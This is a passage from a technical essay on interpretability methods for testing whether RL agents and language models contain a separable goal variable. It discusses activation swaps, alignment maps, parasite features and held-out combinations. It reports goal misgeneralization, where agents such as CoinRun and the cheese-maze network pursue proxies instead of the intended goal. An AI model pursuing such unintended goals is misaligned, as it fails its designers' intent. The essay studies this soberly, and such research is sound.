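The CoinRun agent also shows that one network can contain two different substitutes for the same goal. Its actor chooses moves, and its critic estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. After the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent reached it 114 times and went through every time, as if its goal were to move right. But the critic gave the highest value to standing just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to its estimate. A tester who used the critic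 to find the agent's goal would have found one that did not explain the agent's moves.

How can anyone tell a wrong goal from plain incompetence? Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path τ. The first treats the agent as pursuing some reward R, and averages over the candidates:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R)

Here η(R) is the prior probability of each reward. The second, p_device(τ), is defined the same way but uses simple rules that map what is in front of the agent to a move. The agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward but p_agent is on average larger than p_device. In a grid world, paths that led reliably to the goal's old position met this condition, while paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorised route did not. The criterion depends only on paths, so a network can satisfy it without a separate internal goal.

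### Copying a cheese position into another maze

The network that Mini and colleagues studied receives a picture of the maze and passes it through 15 convolutional layers, which preserve the picture's spatial layout. A layer about halfway through has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the maze seen from above. The researchers inspected the channels by eye and found 11 whose positive activations appeared where the cheese was and moved when the cheese moved.

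If these channels carry only the cheese's position, copying their activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. Copying them from a maze with the cheese in a different place should make the network act as if the cheese were in that place. The researchers tested this in 200 mazes, at the square where the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate. Copying from a maze with a different cheese position changed the most likely move in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the position was the same.

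Neither figure is an IIA. The 40% includes any change of move, even one that leads away from the copied position. The other 60% are not all failures, because the same move may be right for both the old and the copied positions. The 11% is easier to interpret, since it would be zero if the position-only account were correct. Either the channels carry something else that affects the move, or the copied values disturb later layers.

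A second measurement used the average change in action probabilities across every free square of 30 mazes.

| Channels copied | Same cheese position | Random cheese position |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the position changed. But most of their effect remained when the position stayed the same, and Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers look weaker than expected under their hypothesis.

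For grading these swaps, the goal is the cheese position and the environment is the type of wall layout. The training mazes were random and the cheese could be on any free square in the corner region, so training should have paired every familiar position with every familiar type of layout. Swaps between two mazes with cheese in that region are therefore grade 1, and none are grade 2, which would require a familiar position and layout type that training never paired. If the cheese in either maze is outside the region, the swap is grade 3. The 40% and 11% figures are not broken down by grade, so they don't show whether copying works less well outside the training region.

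In the paper's individual mazes, the network went to the copied position when the source maze had its cheese near the top-right corner. When the source maze had its cheese in the bottom-right corner, the network usually went to the top right instead.

The network often ignores real cheese that is far from the corner too, so the swap in the second result may have worked, even though it looks like a failure. The copy may have given the network the same information as real cheese in that position, and the network may have responded as usual. In that case, the diagram is wrong to assume that the planner finds a route to any position it receives. To check, a tester would need to compare each swap with an ordinary run in the base maze with the real cheese moved to the copied position.

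### Writing the position in by hand

Mini and colleagues made a comparison of this kind for a cruder intervention. They removed the cheese, chose a target square, and set the matching activation in a single channel to +5.5. In another version they set the matching activation in all 11 channels to +1.0. They scored each attempt by the probabilities that the network gave to the moves on the shortest route to the target. For a route of t moves, the score is

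P = (π₁ · π₂ · … · πₜ)^(1/t)

where πᵢ is the probability of the i-th correct move. Averaged over the squares of 13 × 13 mazes, P was 0.647 for the single channel and 0.695 for all 11. These numbers sound higher than they are. With a probability of 0.647 at each step, the network would complete a ten-move route without a wrong move only 1.3% of the time, and with 0.695 it would do so 2.6% of the time. (It can still arrive after a detour.)

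Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. The researchers infer that the network also tracks cheese through circuits outside the 11 channels. If so, swapping only those channels would be incomplete even in a familiar maze.

The edits worked less well the farther the target was from the route to the top-right corner. But they raised the probability of reaching the target at every distance, so the later layers make some use of unfamiliar positions. The edits fit none of the three grades because their values do not come from a source run. The researchers tuned the +5.5 by hand on one maze, and unnatural activations may have caused some of the failures.

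### What decides between the cheese and the corner?

Whether the network goes to the cheese or the corner is partly predictable from the maze. Mini and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner, and the straight-line and path distances from the decision square to the cheese. The regression predicted whether the network would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, against 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The network was less likely to reach the cheese when these distances were greater. Removing the distance from the cheese to the corner lowered accuracy to 75.9%, while removing either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point.

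An efficient route planner's choices would depend on the walking distance to the cheese, not the straight-line distance through walls. The researchers conclude that the network has several goals and that seeing cheese nearby activates one of them. If so, the simple diagram of the split is wrong for this network, because the goal it pursues depends on the picture. Adding an arrow from the picture to the goal would fix the diagram and fit the regression. A fixed goal that includes both the cheese and the corner, with a planner that weighs them by distance, also fits the regression and might fix the diagram too.

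Further interventions give some support to the idea that the cheese and the top-right corner influence the network separately. The researchers made a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations in a maze without cheese from its activations in the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector during a run often made the network act as if there were no cheese. They made a "top-right vector" in a similar way, and adding it drew the network towards the corner. Applying both at once produced both effects. But adding the cheese vector did not increase cheese-seeking, and subtracting the top-right vector did not reduce the pull of the corner, so neither vector controls the strength of a goal in both directions.

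A cheese vector from one maze worked in another only when the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze, as one would expect if the network stores its goal as a place.

A network trained to collect several objects can also encode locations in its activations. In Heist, a game from the same collection as CoinRun, the player must fetch a blue, a green and a red key in order before reaching a gem. A small convolutional network trained on Heist represents all four objects in the same channels, at different activation levels. In a cross-shaped maze without locks, the network heads for the blue key first 93% of the time, but adding the same constant to every activation in a late convolutional layer makes it head for the green key first 94% of the time. Setting activations to zero in one arm of the cross makes the network avoid that arm, whichever object is there. A swap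 that seemed to transfer the goal "green key" in one maze might therefore have transferred a location or a stage of the game instead.

### Preferences over objects that never appeared together

Behaviour in unfamiliar situations can still follow a simple rule. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of one colour and shape, such as a red cross, in random 8 × 8 mazes. They then trained some of the agents in a second stage with another object. They put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, in 100 runs for each of 276 pairs. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that no agent had seen in training.

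They gave every object a score for each agent and tested whether the scores could predict its choices:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score(A) − score(B)))

Across 108 agents that had trained with only one object in the maze, scores fitted on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Training did not require this consistency, because these agents had never had to choose between objects.

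Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues found with the yellow gem. The objects and training differed, so a tester can't assume either feature will dominate in a new agent. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted through the second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger, and the agent learned less about the second goal's other feature.

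Brown and Young then tried to predict the preferences from the training history alone. Their model represents an object by a list φ of its features and gives it the value φ · Sw, where w is a list of ten numbers that training changes and S is a fixed matrix that says how readily the agent learns about each feature. Starting from w = 0, training on an object g gives any other object φ′ a value proportional to

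φ′ · SSᵀg / ‖Sᵀg‖²

For example, suppose S gives colour a weight of 1 and shape a weight of 2, with no confusion between features. For an agent trained on a red cross, the denominator is 1² + 2² = 5. A black cross shares only the shape, so it gets 4/5 of the red cross's value, while a red ring shares only the colour and gets 1/5. With one set of 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents in the full study, the model predicted preferences better than the alternatives the researchers tried. It also generalised from agents with one training stage to agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well.

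These agents behave as if they had a compact set of values, which gives some reason to hope that they contain a goal variable. But the preferences are averages over many mazes, so an agent that chose whichever of the cross and the ring was nearer could still have stable average preferences, even though its choice depended on the environment. We also can't tell from the agents' choices whether the ten numbers correspond to anything in the network's activations.

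### A language model on altered grids

Arghal and colleagues, whose failed single-layer swaps are described above, also tested their language-model agent after reflecting, rotating or transposing the grid, or exchanging the start and goal squares. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to success or accuracy over 300 pairs of grids. This is some evidence that the agent does not depend on particular layouts. However, if the original random grids came in all orientations equally often, even an agent that handled some directions badly would have had the same average score after a rotation.

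Useless objects did influence the agent. It always succeeded when it needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal. When the researchers removed the door, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. When two routes to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. As with the cheese, what the agent pursues seems to depend partly on what is in the environment.

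The researchers also trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's activations, to predict whether each square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. On 11 × 11 grids, a probe with a hidden layer classified about 75.7% of squares correctly, and a linear probe about 39.1%. The better probe found the approximate positions of the agent and goal but was less reliable about walls. The gap in accuracy matters for swaps because the rotations that DAS learns can only isolate linear directions, so they might miss a map that a linear probe reads poorly.

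Arghal and colleagues computed the best moves on the map decoded by the probe and found that 82.5% of the agent's moves were among them. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded one, which suggests that many errors came from a faulty picture of the grid rather than a faulty goal. The result would be strong if the decoded map predicted the agent's moves better than the real grid does, but it predicted them slightly or clearly worse at every grid size. Some of the matches must also be coincidences, because there are only four possible moves.

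Nobody outside OpenAI knows which grids and instructions were in this model's training data, so outside researchers cannot tell which swaps produce unseen combinations of goal and environment. To tell, they would need an agent whose training data they control.

### Withholding one combination of elements

In *Thinking agents for zero-shot generalization to qualitatively novel tasks*, the Obelisk Team (2025) built such an agent for a small grid world. The world contains zombies, which chase the agent and reduce its reward; "angels", which kill zombies on contact; and single-use blocks, which can kill a zombie or dig through a door. Training levels could include any two of these elements but never all three.

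The test level combines zombies roaming the open space, angels shut in a room, and one block. Using the block to kill one zombie leaves the others free to attack, so the best plan is to dig out the angels' door and let the angels kill all the zombies. Before acting, the agent plays through three imagined attempts, using a separately trained network to predict what each action will do. This network is a distinct world model by design, and its training also left out the combination.

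The agent rarely opened the angels' door in its first imagined attempt, but it settled on opening it over the following attempts. The team then changed the reward the agent received during imagined attempts whenever an angel killed a zombie. For this experiment, they replaced the agent's world model with the real simulator.

| Reward when an angel kills a zombie | Runs in which the agent opened the angels' door |
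|---|---|
| 2 (as in training) | 86% |
| 0 | 61% |
| −4 | 25% |

This is like a goal swap, except that the change comes through experience instead of swapped activations. The level stays the same while the value of an outcome changes, and the agent's behaviour shifts in the right direction on a combination excluded from training. The 61% need not be a mistake, since the angels still remove a threat when their kills earn nothing. The 25% is harder to justify and suggests that habit also plays a part. The experiment does not show where the recurrent network stores what it learned from the imagined attempts, so it is stronger evidence for flexible behaviour than for a split between goal and environment.

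The agent chose the right door less often with its own world model than with the simulator, and the Obelisk Team identify the world model as an important bottleneck. As with the outdated table, such an agent may fail for reasons other than its goal.

### Robot tasks with held-out combinations

Robotics has larger tests of this kind. CompoSuite is a set of 256 simulated tasks, each of which combines a robot arm, an object, an obstacle and an objective (pick and place, push, put on a shelf, or put in a bin), with four options for each. The objective is a natural candidate for the goal, and the arm, object and obstacle make up the environment, which gives 64 environments with four possible goals each.

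A swap's score depends on which tasks the researchers hold out. *Robotic Manipulation Datasets* describes three ways to split the tasks, and a later study uses a fourth.

In the standard split of *Robotic Manipulation Datasets for Offline Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023), agents train on 224 tasks and are tested on the other 32 without any data for them. If the 32 are drawn at random, the chance that any environment has all four of its objectives withheld is only about 1%. Nearly every withheld task therefore pairs a familiar environment with a familiar objective in a new way, as a grade 2 swap requires.

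A harder split withholds 63 of the 64 tasks that use the IIWA arm. Only three of the withheld tasks share an environment with the one IIWA task left in training. The other 60 have new environments, so swaps into them would be grade 3. *A Large Recurrent Action Model* (2024) withholds all 16 tasks that combine the Panda arm with a wall in front of the object, so their environments are also new and swaps into them would also be grade 3.

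In *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control*, Pham, Hussing and colleagues (2025) eventually solved nearly all the robot tasks they had withheld, but they did so by training new policies rather than by giving one trained agent a new combination. They first trained a generative model on some of the tasks, with a separate encoder for each arm, object, obstacle and objective. The model then produced artificial experience for the withheld tasks, and they trained the new policies on it. If a policy did well enough in the simulator, they added its artificial data to the next round of training. The generative model clearly learned something about how the parts combine. But the final success rate also reflects repeated trials on the withheld tasks, so it overstates what an agent could do on its first attempt at one.

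Other benchmarks hold out different things. *Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation* (2026) introduces RoboCombine, in which robots train on single skills and are tested on two in a row. It has 19 ordered pairs of skills, with 20 attempts at each, and an attempt succeeds only if the robot completes both skills in the right order. Each new combination joins two goals, although the second skill also starts from whatever arrangement the first left. *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks* (2026) lists several more benchmarks, including The Colosseum, which varies robot tasks along 14 environmental dimensions.

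These benchmarks measure behaviour and involve no swaps. Other studies do look inside an agent. Mini and colleagues chose their channels by eye, and Arghal and colleagues copied activations at fixed sites without learning a map. Neither team fitted an alignment map on some combinations of goal and environment and then scored it on withheld ones. Brown and Young did not do this either, and used their held-out pairs only to test the agents' choices.

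CompoSuite could support such an experiment. Each agent receives its task as 16 binary digits, four of which specify the objective. Changing those four digits would only give the agent a different instruction, so the swap has to happen deeper in the network. A tester could train one agent on the 224 tasks and fit a rotation using swaps whose combined task is one of those 224. The tester could then freeze the rotation and score it on swaps whose combined task is one of the other 32. The agent's success rate on those 32 tasks without swaps would show how many of the failures would have happened anyway.

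## Do held-out inputs stop any network from matching any algorithm?

Sutter and colleagues prove that a tester who can choose any alignment map can get a perfect score from almost any network. Their proof shows why a tester should fit the map on some swaps and score it on others, although some held-out swaps are far too easy to pass.

### How to match a network to any algorithm

The rotation in DAS is one kind of alignment map. More generally, a map can be any reversible function φ that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. A goal swap then becomes

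h(new) = φ⁻¹( goal coordinates of φ(h(s)), other coordinates of φ(h(b)) )

The main theorem concerns any algorithm and any network that solve the same task. It guarantees that some φ makes every swap come out as the algorithm predicts, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could list them one after another. This holds for text and for digital images.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always produce different activations.
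3. Every output is reachable from every layer. For each output, some setting of the layer's activations makes the network prefer it to all others.
4. The network is large enough to give each variable in the algorithm its own neuron, in an order that respects the algorithm's arrows, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Most of these assumptions are easy to accept for a modern network. Sutter and colleagues prove that, with unlimited numerical precision, a transformer (the usual architecture of a language model) with random initial weights keeps all information about its input with probability 1. A model with a very large vocabulary could in theory be unable to output some words, but this seems rare in practice.

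The proof builds φ one layer at a time. Countably many inputs produce only countably many activation vectors, while a single coordinate can take uncountably many values. φ can therefore map the vectors so that no two share a value in any coordinate. The goal coordinate alone then identifies the entire source run, including its maze.

A swap combines a serial number from the source run with serial numbers from the base run. No ordinary run produces this mixture, so φ⁻¹ can still map it to any activations. The serial numbers identify both runs, which is enough to work out the algorithm's prediction, so φ⁻¹ can map the mixture to activations that make the network output that prediction. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist, and there are always enough of them to give each mixture its own. The algorithm's computation therefore happens in the map, and the network only turns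 the resulting activations into an output.

The earlier network with six memorised answers meets all five assumptions on its six trained combinations. When a tester copied its goal units directly, it failed the 12 of 36 swaps that created an unseen pairing. With φ constructed as above, it passes all 36. For the swap that pairs the key with maze 2, φ⁻¹ can output activations very close to those for the gem in maze 1, and the network moves right, as the diagram predicts. But the network still moves down when it actually receives the instruction "key" in maze 2. Including grade 2 swaps in the fitting data therefore doesn't prevent an unrestricted map from making such a network pass.

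*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) had already shown that several algorithms can align with the same network and that one algorithm can align with different parts of it. The theorem extends this to every algorithm that solves the task.

### Adding unseen combinations to the fitting data

Suppose the tester also runs the network on the three untrained combinations, so that the map has to handle all nine as inputs. For the key in maze 2, a diagram with a competent planner predicts "right", but the network walks down. No φ can remove this mismatch, because Sutter and colleagues fix how inputs and outputs translate and let φ vary only for the layers in between. The new inputs therefore rule out the diagram, just as the input (1,0) ruled out the chain in Jørgensen's puzzle.

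Other diagrams survive. One has a goal, a world model and a faulty planner that walks down in exactly those three cases. Another has no goal variable, only a single variable with nine values, one for each pairing. Both match the network on all nine inputs, so the theorem supplies a perfect map for each. (Strictly, this requires a small change to the network. Its pair units are all off in the three new cases, which loses information, so some trace of the goal and maze would have to pass through that layer.)

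The same reasoning applies to any set of inputs. Let C(X) be the set of algorithms that give the same outputs as the network on the inputs X. Adding inputs to X can remove algorithms from C(X) but never add any, and every algorithm that remains still has a perfect map. The tester could find the removed algorithms by running the network normally on the new inputs, without any swaps. If a network behaves correctly on every combination, a tester who fits an unrestricted map to all of them cannot distinguish a split from a lookup table.

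### Scoring a frozen map

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. Sutter and colleagues compare it to extreme overfitting and point out that it may be impossible to learn from limited data, or may fail on new inputs. A tester can check for this by fitting the map φ on one set of swaps, freezing it, and scoring it on a set of new ones. A map that only memorized the first set can succeed on the new swaps only by luck.

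One of their experiments produced memorisation of this kind. They trained a three-layer network on the earlier task of judging whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation, using short vectors as the objects. The proposed algorithm copied the first vector into an internal variable and then computed the answer in one step. A flexible non-linear map fitted to 1,000 swaps had an IIA over 0.99 on those same swaps. When fitted to 1.28 million swaps, the map could not exceed 0.55 even on the fitting data. Its IIA on held-out swaps stayed around 0.5, the same as guessing between two answers.

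Held-out swaps were less effective at preventing a match with another algorithm for the same task, which first computes the two equalities and then compares them. With the most complex map, an untrained network with random weights scored over 80% on held-out swaps. The vectors were random, so the map could not have memorised the ones in the test. The map probably learned to compare vectors itself. If so, the high score showed that the map had learned a general rule, even though the network had learned nothing.

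The results for language models were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the correct next word is "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. They tested Pythia models of four sizes, from 31 to 410 million parameters. Before any training, all four reached perfect IIA with non-linear maps. After training, the two smallest still could not do the task, but the maps partly aligned them with the algorithm too. These cases go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

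In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA at every checkpoint, even before the model began to learn the task at about 3,000 training steps. Simpler non-linear maps reached perfect IIA as training went on. Linear maps came close only at the end of training, and their IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy.

### What happened with new names

In these tests, the fitting and test data shared names but no sentences. A map could therefore learn how to make a network output "Juana" and reuse this in new sentences. In an appendix, Sutter and colleagues repeated the test on the largest model with different names in the fitting and test data.

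| Pythia-410m | Non-linear map, new names | Linear map, new names |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | no alignment found | no alignment found |
| Fully trained | perfect IIA | "reasonably high" IIA |

Only the random network failed. The main text mentions this experiment as a case where the map does not generalise, but omits that the trained network passed. Linear maps did not get much worse on the trained network either. They had little room to get worse on the random network, which they had not matched well even with shared names.

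This is direct evidence that a well-chosen held-out set can distinguish a trained network from a random one when the map is powerful, but it covers only one task and one layer of one model. The vector task shows that new inputs do not always have this effect. A flexible map can learn the general rule for comparing two vectors and apply it to any vectors. But a random network has no general rule for representing names, so what the map learns about "Juana" is little help with a new name.

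A tester who wants to use a flexible map could therefore run the same procedure on a random network, with the same fitting data and held-out swaps. If the random network passes, a trained network's success on those swaps is no evidence for the diagram. Sutter and colleagues describe similar remedies from research on probes, where powerful classifiers raised the same worry. Researchers tried measuring how much a probe can memorise and weighing its accuracy against its complexity, but they never settled on a method.

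### New to the map or new to the network?

The names in the last experiment were not in the data used to fit the map, but they were ordinary first names, so they probably appeared in the model's training data. A combination of goal and environment can likewise be missing from the map's fitting data, the agent's training, or both.

| | Familiar to the network | New to the network |
|---|---|---|
| Used to fit the map | Shows that a suitable map exists | Also rules out diagrams that mispredict the network's behaviour |
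| Held out from fitting | Tests whether the map generalises | Tests the map and the network together |

The disjoint-names test belongs in the bottom-left cell. It shows that a map fitted to a trained network can keep working on new inputs of a familiar kind. For a goal in a new environment, we need to know whether the network would keep using the same internal variable on inputs unlike its training data, and the test does not show that.

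Tests in the bottom-right cell address that question, but if one fails, the map may have picked out the wrong directions, or the directions may be right and the network may have stopped using them. The experiment proposed earlier for CompoSuite can't separate these explanations, because the 32 withheld tasks are new to both the map and the agent. A tester could reduce the ambiguity by fitting the rotation on only 192 of the 224 training tasks, then scoring it separately on the other 32 training tasks and on the 32 withheld ones. A low score on both sets would cast doubt on the map, while a low score only on the withheld tasks would suggest that something changes when the agent faces tasks outside its training.

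### Are linear maps strict enough?

Limiting testers to linear maps is an obvious alternative to all this. A linear map can't store a separate entry for every swap, and one experiment by Sutter and colleagues shows that the restriction can work well. They used two formulas that are equivalent in logic:

(a and b) or (b and c)

b and (a or c)

Each letter stands for whether two vectors are equal. The formulas give the same answer on every input, so no new input could distinguish them by behaviour alone. The researchers trained one network to store "a and b" and "b and c" as internal variables, and another to store "b" and "a or c". At the layer that held these variables, linear maps gave perfect IIA for the formula built into each network. IIA for the other formula was about 0.75 in the first network and 0.65 in the second. Non-linear maps almost completely removed the difference.

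Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that the restriction does not always work. They take an ordinary language model that chooses "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one, and imagine adding a neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the model's output. But a linear map can tie it to the direction that controls the verb, so that copying "feminine" from another sentence makes the verb plural. A tester would conclude that the model uses the subject's gender to choose the verb's number.

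The researchers call the result a parasite feature. It combines a discriminative direction, which separates inputs into groups, with a steering direction, which changes the output. The model does not use one to control the other.

The algebra is short. When a tester swaps one coordinate under an invertible linear map, the new activations are

h(new) = h(b) + [ r · (h(s) − h(b)) ] w

The map reads the difference between source and base along the direction r and writes it back along the direction w. With a rotation, r and w are the same. With a more general linear map they can differ, so a tester can read along the direction for gender and write along the direction for verb number.

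Suppose the gender coordinate is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and the verb is plural when the number coordinate is above zero. Both subjects are singular, with a number coordinate of −1. Suppose also that w adds one unit to the number coordinate for each unit of difference in gender. With "man" as the base and "woman" as the source, the difference is 2, so the number coordinate rises from −1 to +1 and the verb becomes plural. If the base and source are swapped, the difference is −2, so the number coordinate falls to −3 and the verb stays singular.

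Real activations vary within each group, which limits how strongly the map can write. The effect has to be large enough to push every base over the threshold when the groups differ, and small enough to leave the output alone when they match. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a parasitic linear map exists whenever

gap / spread > (max + threshold) / (2 × separation)

The gap is the smallest distance between any activation and the steering threshold, and the spread is the largest difference within a group along the discriminative direction. "Max" is the largest value along the steering direction, and the separation is the distance from each group to the midpoint between the groups. The steering and discriminative directions must also be different. The researchers prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions, so the problem can also affect the maps that DAS learns.

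### A gender rule for verbs and a carried one

The researchers then searched for parasites in real models. They made sentences with singular subjects and fitted maps for the absurd rule that a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject a plural one. The maps were only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They rotated the whole layer, then applied a linear transformation to two of the coordinates and swapped one of them. In Pythia-1b, after fitting on 400 pairs of sentences, these maps had strong effects on 50 held-out pairs, while plain rotations had weaker, less consistent effects.

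In two other models, the researchers measured how far a swap at the best layers shifted the odds between the two verb forms. In Qwen2-1.5b, the shift was about 17-fold with the more flexible map and 8-fold with a plain rotation. In GPT2-medium, it was about 12-fold with both. The researchers suggest that the rotations may have found parasites in these models too, but they don't rule out other explanations.

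A high score for the gender rule misleads no one, because nobody would seriously propose that rule. The carry-one case is more worrying because a published benchmark for interpretability methods had proposed the variable as a plausible part of how models add. To add 27 and 64, a person writes down 1 and carries 1 to the tens. If Llama-3.1-8B has an internal variable for the carried digit, copying that variable's value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81.

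Plain rotations failed to find such a variable. The more flexible maps succeeded after fitting on 34,400 pairs, with a held-out test set of 1,000 items. Three further checks suggested that they had found a parasite:

- The direction that separated sums with and without a carry was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer. For a genuine feature, the verb's ordinary agreement with its subject, the two directions could line up.
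- The same method could make the carry variable change the answer by any number from 1 to 9 instead of 10, with at least 96.6% accuracy. The model has no reason to add 7 when it carries.
- Removing the two dimensions that the map used barely affected addition. The model's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with 99.12% ± 0.13 when the researchers removed random pairs of dimensions.

The last result is strong but not conclusive evidence. The drop is small, though larger than the variation among the random controls. The researchers also note that language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component. If the variable they found is a parasite, the model may still represent the carried digit elsewhere, perhaps non-linearly.

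Researchers also disagree about what counts as a false discovery. Makelov and colleagues (2024) described similar "interpretability illusions", in which a swap uses a direction that the model's later layers ignore. Wu and colleagues replied that using such a direction does not make an interpretation wrong. Sutter, Yao and colleagues answer that joining two causally unrelated directions is misleading in itself, even when the model uses both for other purposes. But they admit that "causally unrelated" is hard to define in a deep network, and they offer sufficient conditions instead.

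### Would unseen combinations expose a parasite?

The held-out sets for the gender rule and the carried digit contained more examples of the same kind as the fitting data, so neither tested unfamiliar inputs. Sutter, Yao and colleagues went further in a third task, where Llama had to name the overall sentiment of sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding". They fitted a map for the false rule that entertainment is positive and food is negative, then tested it on sentences with entirely different nouns and adjectives. Swaps between the two topics still made the intended answer about 37 times more likely relative to the other one.

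The non-linear map on a random network therefore failed on new vocabulary, while the linear map on a trained network still worked. The trained model already represents "breakfast" and "dinner" in similar ways, and the parasite generalises to new words because of that similarity. But all the sentences had the same form and used common words. None of the three experiments tested whether a parasite still works on inputs unlike the model's training data.

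The condition for a parasite gives some reason to expect that more varied inputs would help. Adding new inputs while keeping the two directions and the threshold fixed can only shrink the gap or leave it unchanged, because the gap is a minimum over all inputs. It can only increase the spread and the maximum or leave them unchanged, and it cannot improve the separation. Any of these changes makes the condition harder to satisfy, but it can still be possible to satisfy, since the new inputs may produce activations that fall well within the old ranges.

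For a maze walker, the result would depend on what the steering direction does. Suppose that in every maze used for fitting, the coin is to the left of the decision square and the key is to the right. A map could combine a record of the instruction that the agent doesn't use with a direction that makes the agent turn right. Goal swaps would pass in any number of similar mazes but fail in a maze where the key is straight ahead. A steering direction that sent the agent to the key wherever it was would also work in that maze. There would also be more reason to call it part of a goal, since the planner would be responding to it correctly. The map would then be wrong only about how the agent normally sets that direction.

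### Predicting a model's mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

Some evidence suggests that variables found on familiar inputs remain informative on unfamiliar ones. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used such variables to predict whether a language model's answers would be correct. The five tasks were completing sentences with the right name, judging whether a price falls in a given range, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice questions, and a task from research on making models forget Harry Potter.

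The price task illustrates their more successful method. The task is to decide whether an item's price lies between a lower and an upper bound, with all three numbers given in the prompt. The high-level model has variables for comparing the price with each bound.

1. On familiar prompts, with prices in dollars, use DAS to find the directions that carry these variables.
2. Give the model an unfamiliar prompt, such as one with a lira sign, and record its answer and its activations along those directions.
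3. Copy the recorded activations into runs on several familiar prompts.
4. Check how strongly the copied activations lead the model to the answer it gave on the unfamiliar prompt. The stronger the effect, the more likely that answer is to be correct.

If a model has used its normal method, the relevant information should be in the usual place. If the copied activations don't reproduce the answer, the model probably reached it some other way, and the answer deserves less trust. Huang and colleagues chose changes that lowered the model's accuracy, so there were mistakes to predict.

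They scored each method by AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one. On familiar inputs, the methods based on causal variables roughly matched or slightly beat the model's own confidence. On unfamiliar inputs, they clearly beat the alternatives, including confidence scores and probes trained without regard to what the activations do. The swap method raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods.

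This is encouraging for a test of goals because the researchers located the variables on familiar inputs and then used them on unfamiliar ones. If the directions had been artefacts of the fitting data, they should have predicted the model's mistakes poorly under new conditions. The result shows that the success or failure of a swap is evidence of whether the model has kept its method on an unfamiliar input, and it does not require the model to keep that method on all of them.

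However, the study does not rule out that the method relies on a variable the model never uses. A direction could record the correct answer without helping to produce the model's actual answer, and a map could still tie that direction to the output. The swap would then reproduce the model's answer when it was correct and replace it with the correct answer when it was wrong. The method would therefore predict mistakes very well from this unused variable.

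The swaps also went in only one direction, from an unfamiliar source into a familiar base. They tested whether the model formed the variable normally on the new input, but not whether its later layers would respond normally to a familiar value copied into that input. An agent like the one with an outdated table of outcomes would still represent the goal "key" correctly after the maze's corridors cross. Copying that goal from the changed maze into a familiar one would therefore succeed, while copying a goal from a familiar maze into the changed one would fail.

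## When a swap fails in a new environment, is the split at fault?

A swap can fail in a new maze for several reasons, only some of which count against the split. The agent with an outdated table would have failed in the changed maze even without the swap. Another agent might handle the new maze well and fail only because the swap combined activations that never occur together. Its odd move would then be better evidence about the intervention than about the agent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, adds that the network may have redundant circuits for the same behaviour, or that the behaviour may depend on more directions than the tester copied.

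### Activations that no input produces

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls an altered activation divergent if it lies outside the set of activations that the network produces on natural inputs. Swaps can easily create such activations. Suppose a layer has two units and its natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. If the tester takes the first unit from a run at (1, 0) and the second from a run at (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. The paper proves that swaps of single units are certain to stay inside a set only if the set contains every combination of the values its units can take, as a rectangle aligned with the axes does.

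An agent's training often leaves out some combinations of goal and environment. If training never paired the key with maze 1, a grade 2 swap that creates this pairing will produce an activation that never occurred in training, even if the network's split is perfect. Distance from the training activations is therefore not evidence against the split. It is better to compare the swapped activations with those from an ordinary run on the same combination, since the two should match if the split is perfect.

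Grant and colleagues made a similar comparison for three common methods in language models. One adds the average difference between two kinds of input to an activation, another rebuilds the activation from a list of learned features, and the third is a version of DAS. They compared the altered activations with the natural ones that each method was supposed to reproduce. Their main measure was the Earth Mover's Distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match the other set. They also fitted a flat surface to the natural activations nearest each altered one and measured the altered one's distance from it. With all three methods, the Earth Mover's Distance was larger than the baseline for natural activations. The prompts were ordinary, so unfamiliar inputs did not cause the difference.

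### When divergence matters

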